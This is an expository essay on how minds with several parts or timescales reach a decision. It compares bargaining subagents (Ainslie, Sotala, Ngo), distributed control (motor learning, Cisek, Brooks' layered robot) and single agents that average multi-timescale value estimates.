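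Suppose an animal feeding in the open should stay only if the food is worth more than the risk. Its wiring lets one part smell food and another see danger, but gives neither access to both senses. A good design has the smelling part push to stay in proportion to the food, has the seeing part push to leave in proportion to the danger, and lets the stronger push win. The animal then always makes the right decision, even though the smelling part keeps pushing to stay when a predator approaches. Making the smelling part more cautious would only make the animal leave good food in safe places. If one part had access to both senses, it could compare the food and the danger itself, and the conflict would serve no purpose.

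Livnat and Pippenger showed that an optimal system *can* consist of conflicting agents. This refutes the claim that internal conflict must be a defect, but it does not establish how often real conflicts arise in this way.

Bisin and Iantchev (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, asked which of two kinds of mind would win a competition over many generations. In the unitary architecture, three modules, all connected to one another, produce a single decision. In the modular one, two advisory modules work separately and each recommends an action. A third, the motivational module, has its own preferred action and carries out whichever recommendation is closer to it. Mutations accumulate across generations, and harmful mutations are at least as common as mutations that reverse them.

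In a stable environment, a population with modular minds grows faster in the long run than one with unitary minds, even if both kinds of mind use the same energy. Damage anywhere in a unitary mind affects what it does, but a modular mind can often still act correctly when one module is damaged. The motivational module chooses between the recommendations of two advisers. If both recommend the right action, its own preference makes no difference. If one adviser is wrong, the motivational module still chooses the right action as long as its preference is closer to that action than to the wrong one. In effect, any two modules that agree determine the outcome, so the two advisers can together overrule the motivational module, even though it is at the top of the diagram.

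Changing conditions complicate the result. Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unitary mind can respond to finer changes in its surroundings but uses more energy, since it has more connections to maintain. The modular mind then beats the unitary mind only if its responses are precise enough.

Their numerical example shows how conflict can persist. When the environment never changes, 63% of the modular population end up with modules that disagree, but nearly all of them still act correctly. When the environment flips between two states every generation, the figure rises to 78%, and in any generation between 45% and 90% of the population take the wrong action for the conditions. The conflict benefits the population because some lineages are already suited to the next change, or need fewer mutations to become so. But some individuals have modules with the right policy for each state and still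 take a compromise action that suits neither.

Much of the result for stable environments follows from the assumption that every harmful mutation impairs the unitary mind. In those environments, selection favors having a spare adviser, and the disagreement between advisers is a harmless by-product. The advisers do not negotiate. Bisin and Iantchev present their work as support for planner-doer models, and show that two advisers with different degrees of restraint, under a motivational module with the planner's goals, approximate Thaler and Shefrin's model. Evidence that a mind contains conflicting parts therefore does not indicate whether those parts bargain with one another or obey a controller.

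### Subagents that bid

In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Kaj Sotala (2019), who writes about psychology and artificial intelligence, tries to explain how a mind made of subagents with no simple hierarchy behaves sensibly most of the time. Sotala calls people coherent if they switch to a better strategy for achieving their goals when they become aware of one. This standard differs from immunity to sure loss, because an agent could meet it and still have circular preferences.

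Sotala draws on Internal Family Systems, a form of psychotherapy that treats the mind as a group of parts. One subagent plans in a straightforward way. Others, called protectors, try to keep the person out of situations that were once disastrous, and they can override the planner. His example is Eric, who learned as a child that refusing a request was unsafe, so one protector makes him agree to everything. As an adult he has no time left for himself, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask for things. When that fails too, a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse. No part designed this clumsy arrangement, but each new protector corrects a problem that the previous one caused.

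For everyday choices, Sotala borrows a model from neuroscience in which brain systems send competing bids for or against an action to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, until one action prevails. A bid reflects a subagent's estimate of how likely the action is to be good or bad, and its weight depends on how much is at stake. In an invented example, Eric's planner puts the chance that saying no would be better at 90%, with a weight of 1, while a protector puts the chance that it would be dangerous at 80%, with a weight of 3. Multiplying each estimate by its weight gives 0.9 for saying no and 2.4 against, so he says yes. If Eric goes back over the old memories and the protector's estimate falls to 20%, while his goals and the weights stay the same, the bid against drops to 0.6 and he can refuse.

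On this view akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement, is a disagreement between subsystems. A smoker may have read that smoking will harm him, but he has experienced the enjoyment of cigarettes directly, and the harm is remote. Sotala concludes that such a person doesn't know, as a whole, that quitting would be better, because only some of his subsystems are convinced. People change when the mind as a whole finds the new behaviour sufficiently likely to be better, no heavily weighted protector blocks it, and they have enough slack to try it.

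Sotala also quotes a story from Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* that comes closer to bargaining between parts. Minsky was falling asleep while working on a problem, and kept himself awake by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. He described this as his agency for Work exploiting Anger to stop Sleep. He suggested that evolution had removed direct ways for one part to control another, because a creature that could switch off hunger or pain would soon die. The parts therefore have to influence one another indirectly.

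This account describes how the parts might fit together, but it has no equations for predicting a particular choice. Much of the explanation depends on the weights. If an observer can infer them only from what Eric does, any behaviour will fit some set of weights.

### Markets, auctions and votes inside one agent

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, takes the idea of bargaining more literally. He writes mainly about how the goals of AI systems might change as the systems learn more, but he applies the same picture to people, companies and countries. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) considers a medieval believer whose chief goal is to get his soul into heaven, and who then discovers that there are no souls. He could drop the goal or adapt it, for instance into avoiding torture while he lives. Ngo proposes that a bargain settles such cases. He assumes that goals behave like subagents that are aware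 of their situation and protect their own interests. He also assumes that the agent has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and that outside incentives can strengthen or weaken each side's position without dominating the result. A simple goal could then keep its influence among much cleverer ones because it secured its place early.

Subagents could combine their preferences by adding them up with fixed weights. Suppose one part of a person wants only hours of painting, another wants only hours of music, and each values every extra hour equally. Whichever part has the larger weight then gets every evening, and equal weights leave the person indifferent between all ways of dividing the evenings. Ngo takes this as a sign that something is missing, since no weighting makes the person value a fair split. This is less of a problem if each extra hour is worth less than the last,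 because fixed weights then usually give both parts some time. But a part would still gain by exaggerating how much it cares.

Ngo therefore suggests that the parts should agree on procedures, which can also cover unforeseen choices, and prefer procedures that reward honesty. For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market in which subagents buy and sell claims about what will happen. The price of a claim serves as the whole agent's degree of belief in it, and a subagent that keeps predicting badly runs out of money and influence.

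He proposes an auction for actions, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and then collect the reward it brings. A subagent that expects a cake to bring 10 units gains nothing by bidding 15, because it would lose 5 if it won. This would remove the incentive to exaggerate that made Brocas and Carrillo's short-sighted system unreliable. The auction could still favor subagents with short time horizons, because one that pays today for a benefit next month has its money tied up for weeks, while one that buys a cake can bid again within the hour.

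Subagents need a different procedure for choosing goals, because no later event shows which goal was correct, so a market has nothing to pay out on. Ngo favours voting with a random ballot, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. If a painting subagent and a music subagent have one vote each, and each values its own choice at 10 and the other's at 0, each has an expected value of 5. If both value an evening at the opera with a sketchbook at 7, they do better by both voting for it. But either could raise its expected value to 8.5 by promising to vote for the opera and then voting for its own favourite, so the compromise requires each to be able to trust the other.

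Prediction markets, auctions and voting rules all have mathematical theories. It is an unproven hypothesis that goal-directed parts would settle on this combination, and that the result would behave like a single agent with beliefs and goals. Ngo calls his picture of coalitions "speculative and vague", and says one of his aims is to make it formal enough to yield predictions.

### What enforces an internal bargain

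A person who promises herself on Monday to skip Friday's cake may by Friday think the promise was a mistake. She has no court to enforce it, as two firms would have for a contract.

Ainslie replies that the bargain enforces itself. The walker doesn't have to decide to punish herself for a lapse, because the lapse itself gives her good reason to expect less of herself. But this penalty exists only while she has later choices to protect. Suppose she knows the bakery will close after her fourth visit. On that visit she has no later choices at stake, so she buys the cake. On the third visit she can foresee this, so going without would protect nothing, and she buys one then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier visit, including today's. The four-visit bundle would persuade someone who could bind herself in advance, but precedent alone can sustain restraint only if the person can't identify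 the last occasion. The theory avoids this problem in most cases, because most temptations have no set end date.

Forgiveness creates another difficulty. After a lapse, the walker would do best to declare a fresh start and go without from then on. But if she can foresee that she will forgive herself, a lapse carries no penalty. Ainslie's discussion of addiction suggests that fresh starts can't be repeated indefinitely, because someone who has broken many resolutions finds each new one harder to believe, until she can no longer believe any. He calls this a kind of bankruptcy. He reads the advice of Alcoholics Anonymous and similar groups, to resolve on sobriety for one day at a time, as a way to restart the bargaining when there is very little trust. On this account internal enforcement is real but can fail, which fits the experiments in which compulsion changed people's choices more than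 a hint did.

Ngo faces a harder version of the problem because his agents become cleverer over time. An early self may know too little to predict whether a later self will keep a commitment, and the commitment may turn out to be badly misguided. He suggests an argument from symmetry, that if I break my past self's promises, my future self may break mine. He raises the possibility that many agents would therefore converge on keeping promises, because each expects the others to do so. But the symmetry is imperfect, since a self that breaks an old promise benefits immediately and may have made few promises of its own that it wants kept.

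### Whether the parts can bargain at all

Ainslie's players cannot make each other offers, since Monday's self and Friday's self never meet. At the bakery door, one person predicts her own behaviour and responds to the prediction. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, bundling involves metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, because the person has to put together a series of rewards before any of them has arrived. A part that responded only to the cake in front of it could not do that. So the account seems to need something that can consider the whole series, and a critic could argue that this is a controller.

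Defenders of bargaining can answer that surveying the series is different from ruling. The walker learns from the forecast what is at stake, and her ordinary impatience then determines what she does. Scott-Kakures (2002), reviewing *Breakdown of Will*, stresses that Ainslie sees the will as a situation in which interests compete and partly cooperate, not as an organ.

But this defence makes the separate parties seem unnecessary. A single person with hyperbolic preferences who believes that today's choice predicts later ones will behave exactly as the table shows. The bundling experiments can't distinguish her from a coalition of interests, so they don't justify dividing her into subagents. Rationalisation is better evidence for subagents, because the reasons for an exception tend to appear when the reward is near and lose their appeal afterwards, as though an interest had produced them. A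 single person who reasons badly under temptation might also make exceptions this way, though.

Sotala allows for a modest reading of his own view, in which subagents are passive sets of beliefs that one system consults in turn. Such subagents cannot negotiate, but this changes little in his model, because a protector only has to react to danger and send a strong signal. Ngo's view does not allow such a modest reading, because his auctions and votes require parts that pursue their interests with some understanding of their position. He thinks this is plausible for large subagents, such as one that corresponds to a whole worldview, but less plausible the smaller the subagent is. The reflexes and habits that make up most of a walker's fast processes are among the smaller ones.

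Parts that are too simple to make a deal can still compete. In the model that Sotala borrows, a successful bid suppresses its rivals through loops in the brain, so a small lead can grow until one action takes over. The smelling and seeing parts of the feeding animal also settle their conflict by strength alone. Such a contest can produce a single action without an agreement or a part that chooses the winner.

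## The view that control is spread across the whole system

Some researchers think that an agent can work without a part that allocates control and without bargaining between its parts. On their view, orderly behaviour results when each part responds to signals that the other parts have helped to produce. The parts need no interests of their own. The smallest worked example comes from research on how people learn movements.

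### Two memories that share an error

Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, had fourteen people hold the handle of a robot arm and reach for targets 10 cm away. The robot pushed each person's hand sideways, harder the faster it moved, and people learned to push back. Smith and colleagues explain the learning with two memories. Let $x_f$ and $x_s$ be the sideways pushes that the fast and slow memories contribute on reach number $n$, and let $F$ be the push that would cancel the robot's force. The person's push is the sum of the two contributions, and the error is the shortfall:

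$$e(n) = F(n) - x_f(n) - x_s(n).$$

Both memories then change in response to the same error:

$$x_f(n+1) = A_f\,x_f(n) + B_f\,e(n), \qquad x_s(n+1) = A_s\,x_s(n) + B_s\,e(n).$$

Here $A$ is the fraction of a memory that survives to the next reach, and $B$ is the fraction of the error that the memory takes up. The best-fitting values were $A_f = 0.59$ and $B_f = 0.21$ for the fast memory, and $A_s = 0.992$ and $B_s = 0.02$ for the slow one. The fast memory therefore takes up about ten times as much of each error, but loses 41% of its contents before the next reach. The time constants are about 2 reaches for the fast memory and 125 for the slow one, although both memories update once per reach.

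The two memories send no signals to each other and interact only because any error that one corrects is no longer there for the other to learn from. *Towards a neuro-computational account of prism adaptation* describes them as competing to learn from the error.

The model makes an odd prediction about a person who practises against one force, then meets the opposite force just long enough for what they learned first to seem lost, and then makes reaches in which the error is always zero. With the fitted values, it predicts the following pushes, on a scale where 1 would cancel the first force completely.

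| Stage | Fast memory | Slow memory | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 120 reaches against the first force | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| After 15 more against the opposite force | −0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| After 10 more with no error | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After 90 with no error | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

At the second stage the person seems to have forgotten the first force, but the slow memory still holds 40% of what it had, and the fast memory masks it. Without errors, neither memory learns and both decay. The fast memory is gone within a few reaches, so the old push comes back with no further training.

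To test this, Smith and colleagues programmed the robot to create a stiff virtual channel, which kept the hand within 0.6 mm of a straight line while they measured how hard people pushed against its sides. At first, people either didn't push or pushed slightly in the direction opposite to the one they had originally learned. Over the next ten to twenty reaches, the push returned towards the original direction, then slowly faded. This happened in both groups of seven, which had learned to resist opposite forces. A model with a single memory predicts no rebound. An earlier model, in which one memory handles increases and the other decreases, predicts a rebound only if the two forget at different rates, and that rebound would always go in the same direction, whatever the person had learned first.

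The slow memory also explains why people relearn a force faster than they first learned it, and why they are slow to learn the opposite force. In both cases, the slow memory is still biased towards the first force.

The two memories divide the work although nothing assigns it, but their coordination depends on the error signal. In the channel experiment, once the error was gone, people began pushing against a force that no longer existed. The model also assumes that the person is trying to reach in a straight line. It shows how parts can share a task without a controller to divide it, but does not explain what set the task.

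Smith and colleagues point out that a different wiring would produce exactly the same behaviour. In this version, the two survival fractions are unchanged, but only the fast memory learns from the error, taking up 23% of it, and the slow memory gains about 3.5% of the fast memory's contents at each reach. The total push is the same for any sequence of forces, so no experiment on normal behaviour alone could tell the two versions apart. The fast part now trains the slow one, which reverses the usual picture of slow parts governing fast ones. Both memories might even belong to a single synapse (a junction between two neurons). *Computational neurorehabilitation* likewise calls it unclear whether one neural system holds all of these timescales or several systems do.

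Two memories are probably too few. In *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, people practised one task for different lengths of time and then learned the opposite task. The differences between them lasted longer than the model predicted, which suggests a third, slower process. *Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation* argues that skills that take months to master, such as using chopsticks, need slower memories still. Another memory can easily be added to such a system without changing any other part, because it only has to receive the same error and add its output to the total.

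### Consensus between brain regions

Adding outputs works for pushes, but if a walker is equally inclined to pass a puddle on the left or the right, averaging the two would lead straight through it. The neuroscientist Paul Cisek proposed in 2012 that the brain settles such choices by "distributed consensus". *Limb apraxia and the “affordance competition hypothesis”* explains that, in his account, several regions represent the possible actions at the same time, and the actions compete within each region. Connections between regions run in both directions, so a decision that begins to form in one region spreads to the others.

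Two regions can agree without an arbiter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each region has a lean, positive for left and negative for right. At each step, a region's new lean is 1.1 times its old lean plus 0.2 times the other region's old lean. The parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, starts at 0.3 because the left side looks drier. The frontal cortex starts at −0.1 because the walker usually keeps right. The sum of the two leans grows by 30% a step, while the gap between them shrinks by 10%. The frontal lean turns positive on the second step, and by the ninth the leans are 1.14 and 0.98. If the frontal region had started with the stronger lean, at −0.3 against 0.1, both regions would have ended up leaning right.

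Whether the regions agree depends on how strongly they are connected. If each region gave the other's lean a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.2, the parietal lean would reach 1 on the thirteenth step, while the frontal lean was still at −0.22. If a lean of 1 is enough to start a movement, the walker would set off to the left while the frontal region still leaned to the right.

In Cisek's model, according to *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, the first region to commit to an action influences the others. Different regions can commit first. A decision based on visible features might appear first in the parietal cortex, while one based on an abstract rule might appear first in the frontal cortex and spread backwards.

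Competition can also happen at several levels. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* describes theories in which single attributes compete, as well as whole options. At the bakery, the taste of one cake would compete with the taste of another, and their prices would compete too. The results would feed into a competition between the whole cakes. Information moves through such a system in a certain order, but no stage has to collect all of it and make the decision.

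If the leading region changes with the kind of decision, it is hard to argue that one region is always in control. But timing alone is weak evidence, because a region that settles first may be responding to a signal from somewhere that nobody was recording.

### Control without controllers

In *Control without Controllers*, Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden (2017) apply similar reasoning to executive control, the regulation of thought and behaviour. Most accounts assume that the brain has specialised modules for it. Eisenreich and colleagues find this intuitive because control and the process under control are distinct ideas, but the brain need not contain a separate organ for each idea. In a distributed system, the units that do the basic processing also do the controlling, and control can emerge from simple rules for how they interact. Eisenreich and colleagues use social animals and group-living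 insects as models, then re-examine the neuroscience of executive control for evidence that brains work similarly.

*Can leaderless societies get stuff done?* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) reports a study, inspired by honeybees, in which decentralised decision-making did at least as well as centralised decision-making. Leaderless groups may even do better if they communicate well and have the right mix of risk-takers and cautious followers. According to *Decision Making in Plants*, bacteria also have no central executive, and choose between behaviours by measuring their surroundings and evaluating the result against what they need to stay alive.

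Unlike an insect colony, though, a brain may have parts that could act as a central controller. Seeley (2002), in *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*, argues that a biological system organises itself when it has many subunits that lack the communication or computational abilities needed for central control. A central controller must be well informed and highly intelligent, and no single bee or neuron could do that job. But a large brain area connected to most of the others might be well enough informed, so Seeley's argument supports distributed control among neurons more than among areas.

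If one region supervises the rest, a theory also has to explain how that region decides what the rest should do, and putting a second supervisor inside the first only postpones the question. Zink, Lenartowicz and Markett (2021), in *A new era for executive function research*, call the traditional central executive "all-powerful but ill-defined" and say that efforts to pin control to particular regions have not led to a breakthrough. The need to explain the supervisor is a good argument against controllers that are as clever as the behaviour they are supposed to explain, but it has no force against simpler ones. A thermostat, for example, controls a boiler, and a strip of metal that bends when it warms is enough to explain how the thermostat works.

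Regions could also differ in how much control they have. Tang, Giusti and colleagues (2017), in *Developmental increases in white matter network controllability*, scanned the brains of 882 people aged 8 to 22 and mapped the wiring between 234 regions. They used the wiring to calculate how well each region could move the whole brain from one pattern of activity to another, with separate scores for small and large changes. Regions that scored high for small changes tended to score low for large ones (a correlation of −0.76). Earlier work had found that the regions suited to large changes lie disproportionately in areas associated with cognitive control.

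On this measure, every region has some influence and no region is best at everything, but some have far more influence than others. The scores are predictions, based on anatomy, of how strongly each region can affect the system, and a region could score high without setting the system's goals.

Badre, in *Brain Networks for Cognitive Control*, says that whether the brain has one executive controller, several or none is one of the oldest questions in the field, and that no one has a definitive answer. Zhou, Ochsner and Bassett (2025), in *Neural dynamics of cognitive control*, examine how cultural ideas about power, morality and rationality have become entangled with the definition of control. Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by removing a supposed controller and observing what happens, as Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues (2025) did in *Cognitive control of behavior and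 hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex*.

### Robots whose layers override one another

Engineers can avoid much of the argument about definitions because they know what they have built. In the 1980s, most designers of mobile robots passed information along a chain from sensing to mapping, planning and movement, so nothing worked until every link was built. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) instead describes a robot built in layers, each adding a complete behaviour. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 finds distant places that look reachable and heads for them. Each layer keeps running unchanged after the next is added.

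The layers consist of small modules that send messages along wires. The modules share no memory and never acknowledge messages, which often get lost. A higher layer can override a lower one by *suppressing* a module's normal input, replacing it with its own message for a fixed time. It can also *inhibit* a module, blocking its output for a fixed time. If the higher layer stops sending messages, the override expires and the lower layer's messages get through again.

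For example, a module in layer 0 called Feelforce treats every object the sonar detects as a repelling force and adds these forces into one. Another module, Runaway, monitors the combined force and sends a command to move away when the force becomes significant. A module in layer 1 called Avoid combines the same force with a desired heading to compute a compromise direction, and its command suppresses Runaway's. Meanwhile, another module in layer 0 sends a halt signal whenever something is directly ahead, whether or not the robot is moving.

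With only layer 0 switched on, the robot moved to an empty space and stayed there until something approached, and two people could herd it through a doorway. With layer 2 on, it made detours around people who walked in front of it and still usually reached its goal. Sometimes faulty sonar readings led it to choose a goal on the far side of a wall. The pull of the goal and the push of the wall then nearly cancelled out, and the robot stopped. No module could detect that the goal was impossible, but one looked for a new goal whenever the robot had been idle for a few seconds, which got it moving again.

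Brooks concluded that a mobile robot needs no central control module. His robot still has some hierarchy, because the planner in layer 2 sends Avoid a heading as a target. But the planner has much less control over whether the robot moves than over where it goes. If the planner fails, the robot keeps wandering and dodging, whereas the textbook's delivery robot, which has an ordinary hierarchy, has nothing to steer towards until its top layer supplies a place. If the planner sends a heading towards a wall, Avoid alters it, and layer 0 can still stop the motors.

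Brooks decided which wires would override which, so he had settled many of the conflicts before he switched the robot on. In an animal, evolution and learning would have to settle them. The physical robot had also spent only a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room, and Brooks had built only the first three of the eight levels of competence he had planned, with the third still incomplete. The robot is good evidence about avoiding obstacles and reaching nearby places, but little evidence about plans that last for months.

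### Slow averages that fast parts produce

Brooks designed the slower layers of his robot separately from the fast ones, but in a society, slow variables can arise as averages over fast events. Individuals can then use these averages to guide their decisions when the events themselves fluctuate too much to be useful. DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack (2011) set out this idea, which runs through Jessica Flack's research on animal groups, in *Evidence of strategic periodicities in collective conflict dynamics*.

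A monkey's reputation could be a running average of its fights. After each fight, its new reputation would be 0.99 times the old one, plus 0.01 if it won. If it starts at 0.5 and wins four fights in five, its reputation will be about 0.69 after a hundred fights. A single defeat lowers it by less than 0.01. If rivals back down from any monkey with a reputation above 0.7, the reputation produced by past fights also determines which later fights take place.

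The room temperatures in Simon's building were also slow averages, but nothing in the rooms made decisions in response to them. The monkeys do make decisions in response to reputation, and the events that result keep changing it. Influence runs in both directions, so choosing one as the real line of command would be arbitrary. A defender of hierarchy could still say that reputation governs because it is the slow variable, but it isn't part of the group the way a planner is part of a person, since it consists of memories in many heads.

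DeDeo, Krakauer and Flack looked for such timescales in a captive group of 84 pigtailed macaques. The typical fight lasted fifteen seconds, with about four minutes of peace before the next. The mature animals' willingness to join fights rose and fell over about an hour, and also over eleven to twenty-four hours. A fixed daily routine could explain the pattern for the mature animals as a whole, but DeDeo and colleagues attribute many of the rhythms among particular classes of animal to strategic responses to other animals' behavior.

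This is evidence that the society has slow rhythms that don't come from an outside clock, though it doesn't directly show that averages influence the fights. Control in the group was also less evenly spread than the word "distributed" suggests, since four powerful animals did most of the effective policing of conflicts.

### The cost of wiring

The strongest objection to this view is the number of connections it requires. *The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) considers how a brain could choose between many systems that compete for the same muscles. If each of $n$ systems has to inhibit every other, the brain needs $n(n-1)$ links. If each system instead sends a signal to a central selector and receives one back, the brain needs about $2n$. For twenty systems, that is 380 links against 40, and a twenty-first would add 40 links to the first design but only two to the second.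 Since neural wiring takes up space and energy, natural selection should favour the central design.

Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney proposed that vertebrates have such a selector in the basal ganglia, the same deep structures that weigh the bids in Sotala's account. Their output normally holds the competing systems back. When there is a strong request, they lift this restraint from one system and keep it on the others.

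The comparison is less lopsided if most pairs of rivals never conflict. Blinking does not interfere with walking, so the two need no link. If twenty rivals fall into four groups of five, and the members of each group compete only with each other for one set of muscles, mutual inhibition takes only 80 links. The rivals could also share a single pool of inhibition. Each rival would excite the pool, and the pool would dampen all of them equally until only the strongest was still active. That design needs just 40 links, but it does so by adding a hub, which largely supports the argument that a hub saves wiring.

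A brain might also use both a central selector and competition within the cortex. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* describes a simulation in which the basal ganglia, acting as the central selector, could choose between two actions with the competition inside the cortex switched off. The cortex could also choose without output from the basal ganglia, though it was generally slower. With both working, the choice after learning was faster if they favoured the same action and slower if they favoured different ones. However, the simulation had only two options, and the wiring argument becomes serious when there are many.

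### Whether a selector is in charge

If the basal ganglia work as Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney proposed, the brain has a part that allocates control, and the strongest version of the distributed view is false. But a selector that merely lets the strongest request through isn't a controlling part in the sense used so far, because it sets no targets. The request to walk on, for example, already specifies walking on. Like a rota or a coin toss, the selector only determines which request goes through, though it does so by their strength.

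Scientific American's *Is Your Nervous System a Democracy or a Dictatorship?* explains that, for some behaviours, a single "dictator neuron" triggers a whole set of movements. Such neurons are an exception to the idea that large numbers of neurons always share the work of starting an action. But if other cells determine when a dictator neuron fires, it is more a trigger than a controller. It also isn't a dictator in the decision-theoretic sense, because it has no preferences.

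The case changes if the selector favours some rivals over others. If the request for cake has a strength of 5 and the request to walk on has a strength of 8, a neutral selector chooses walking. A selector that halves every request from the walking request's source compares 5 with 4 and chooses cake. These weights partly play the role that preferences play in other models, so their origin matters. If years of rewards gradually shaped them, no part of the system had to choose them, and the distributed view still holds in a weaker form. But if another region can change them to suit its own plan, that region controls the outcome without sending a command to a muscle. To find out whether the selector is in charge, researchers therefore need to learn what changes its weights as well as how it picks a winner.

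## The view that there is one agent which keeps many timescales

A selector of the kind that Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney proposed needs separate requests to choose between. Sceptics doubt that an agent with several timescales must have several parts making such requests. One ship's captain can use a forecast for the next hour and another for the next week. In the same way, an agent could keep short and long memories, and look both near and far ahead, while a single decision process used all the results. Smith and colleagues left this possibility open by allowing that the fast and slow memories for reaching might belong to one synapse.

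### One value for each horizon

Reinforcement learning has an exact recipe for such an agent. In temporal-difference learning, its standard rule, the agent keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of the rewards that should follow each situation $s$, and corrects it after every step. To keep several horizons, it runs the rule several times in parallel, once for each discount factor $\gamma_i$:

$$V_i(s) \leftarrow V_i(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma_i V_i(s') - V_i(s)\,].$$

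Here $r$ is the reward on that step, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than estimated.

Suppose a light signals a reward of 10 after a delay of three steps. With a discount factor of 0.6, the estimate for the light settles at $10 \times 0.6^3$, or 2.16. With 0.9 it settles at 7.29, and with 0.99 at 9.70. All three estimates update from the same experience at the same moments, so they have the same update rate and differ only in horizon. An estimate is not an action, so something else has to turn the three numbers into behaviour. The simplest method is to average them.

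### How exponential curves average to a hyperbola

Let the discount factors spread evenly over all the values between 0 and 1. The average weight on a reward $t$ steps away is then

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t\,d\gamma = \left[\frac{\gamma^{t+1}}{t+1}\right]_0^1 = \frac{1}{1+t}.$$

This is exactly Ainslie's hyperbolic curve with $k = 1$. If a step is a day, the walker at the bakery also discounts this way. At the door, going without cake was worth 40 to her, which is the average of $100\gamma^{1.5}$ over all discount factors. She could be one person who averages many estimates, so the shape of her curve is not evidence of competing interests.

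The average's discount rate falls with delay because the curves with low discount factors approach zero first, leaving mostly those with high factors. This falling rate can also make a preference reverse as rewards come closer. A few curves are enough to approximate the exact average at short delays. Ten evenly spaced factors from 0.05 to 0.95 give an average of 0.249 after three steps, compared with the exact 0.25, but 0.022 after thirty steps, compared with 0.032. Weighting the factors unevenly changes the curve. For example, giving each factor $\gamma$ a weight of $2\gamma$ produces $1/(1 + t/2)$, which is half as steep at the start.

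The integral can also be read in a way that needs only one estimate. Suppose that a reward has the same chance $\gamma$ of surviving each day, and that the agent does not know $\gamma$ and treats all values as equally likely. The chance that the reward is still there after $t$ days is the average of $\gamma^t$, which is again $1/(1+t)$. An agent that multiplied each reward by its chance of survival would therefore discount hyperbolically simply because it is uncertain about $\gamma$. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* that non-exponential discounting can be optimal, depending on how uncertain the environment is.

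### Micro-agents that vote

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) uses the same mathematics, but its components are "micro-agents". Each has a discount factor between 0 and 1, its own value estimates, and its own hypothesis about what situation the animal is in and how long it has been there. Only the macro-agent, which represents the whole animal, can act, and it does so by what Kurth-Nelson and Redish call a vote.

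They tested the model with two simulated levers, one of which gave a larger reward after a longer delay. For each setting of one delay, they looked for the other delay at which the macro-agent pressed both levers equally often. Suppose the larger reward is twice the smaller one. If the delay to the smaller reward grows by one second, the delay to the larger must grow by one second to keep an exponential discounter indifferent, and by two seconds to keep a hyperbolic discounter indifferent. The macro-agent followed the hyperbolic pattern even though every micro-agent discounted exponentially.

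The model also shows why the estimates have to stay separate. If a ten-step delay is a single wait, a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$ multiplies the reward by 1/11. If the delay is instead a chain of ten one-step situations, a learner that discounts hyperbolically at each step multiplies the reward by 1/2 ten times, which leaves 1/1024. Averaging over micro-agents doesn't help if they all share one table of values, because the model then averages again at every step. If each micro-agent keeps its own table and the model averages them only when it makes a choice, the result is 1/11 in both cases. This is a good argument for keeping separate records, but keeping them doesn't require parts with their own goals.

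In the vote, each micro-agent estimates the value of every action, the macro-agent adds up the estimates, and actions with higher totals are more likely to win. If each micro-agent instead cast one vote for the lever it valued more, the majority would always side with the micro-agent in the middle, whose discount factor is 0.5, and the animal would discount exponentially. So the animal discounts hyperbolically only because the macro-agent averages the estimates, as a single agent would average several estimates of its own.

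The separate beliefs look more like separate minds. In one simulation, nothing in the surroundings marks the moment when an action becomes available. The micro-agents switch one by one to the hypothesis that this moment has arrived, and the animal becomes more likely to act as more of them switch. Once it acts, the rest have to switch too. But if 70 out of 100 micro-agents have switched, a sceptic can describe this as one animal that is about 70% sure. Kurth-Nelson and Redish treat the separate beliefs and the separate discount factors as independent hypotheses, and only the discount factors are needed to produce the hyperbola.

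They regard models with one patient and one impatient system as the special case of two micro-agents, and cite brain imaging that suggests there are intermediate time horizons as well. On this reading, planner-doer models divide a continuous range of horizons into two and treat each half as a person.

### Separating a reward's size from its timing

Averaging discards most of the information in a set of estimates. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 6 after two steps is worth 4.86 and a reward of 10 after seven steps is worth 4.78, so an agent with only that factor can hardly distinguish them. With a factor of 0.6, they are worth 2.16 and 0.28. Dividing each reward's value at 0.6 by its value at 0.9 cancels the size of the reward and leaves $(0.6/0.9)^t$, where $t$ is the delay. This ratio is 0.44 for the near reward and 0.06 for the far one. An agent with both factors can work out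 the delay from the ratio, and then the size from the delay and either value.

Masset and colleagues explain the general case with the Laplace transform, which describes a curve over time by a set of totals. Each total adds up the curve, giving later points less weight at a particular rate. Given the totals for all rates, one can recover the original curve. A value with discount factor $\gamma$ is such a total, so the values for all discount factors together determine the expected reward at each future time. A real agent has only some of these values, and they are noisy, so it can recover the expected rewards only approximately.

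Masset and colleagues simulated an agent on a track of fifteen positions with one reward, whose size and position changed from episode to episode. The agent first learned the value of the starting cue with discount factors of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. A small separate network then learned by trial and error to produce a report from the three values. The comparison agents had three copies of a single factor, so their networks also received three values. The agents with different factors could report when the reward would come, regardless of its size, and could also report its hyperbolically discounted value.

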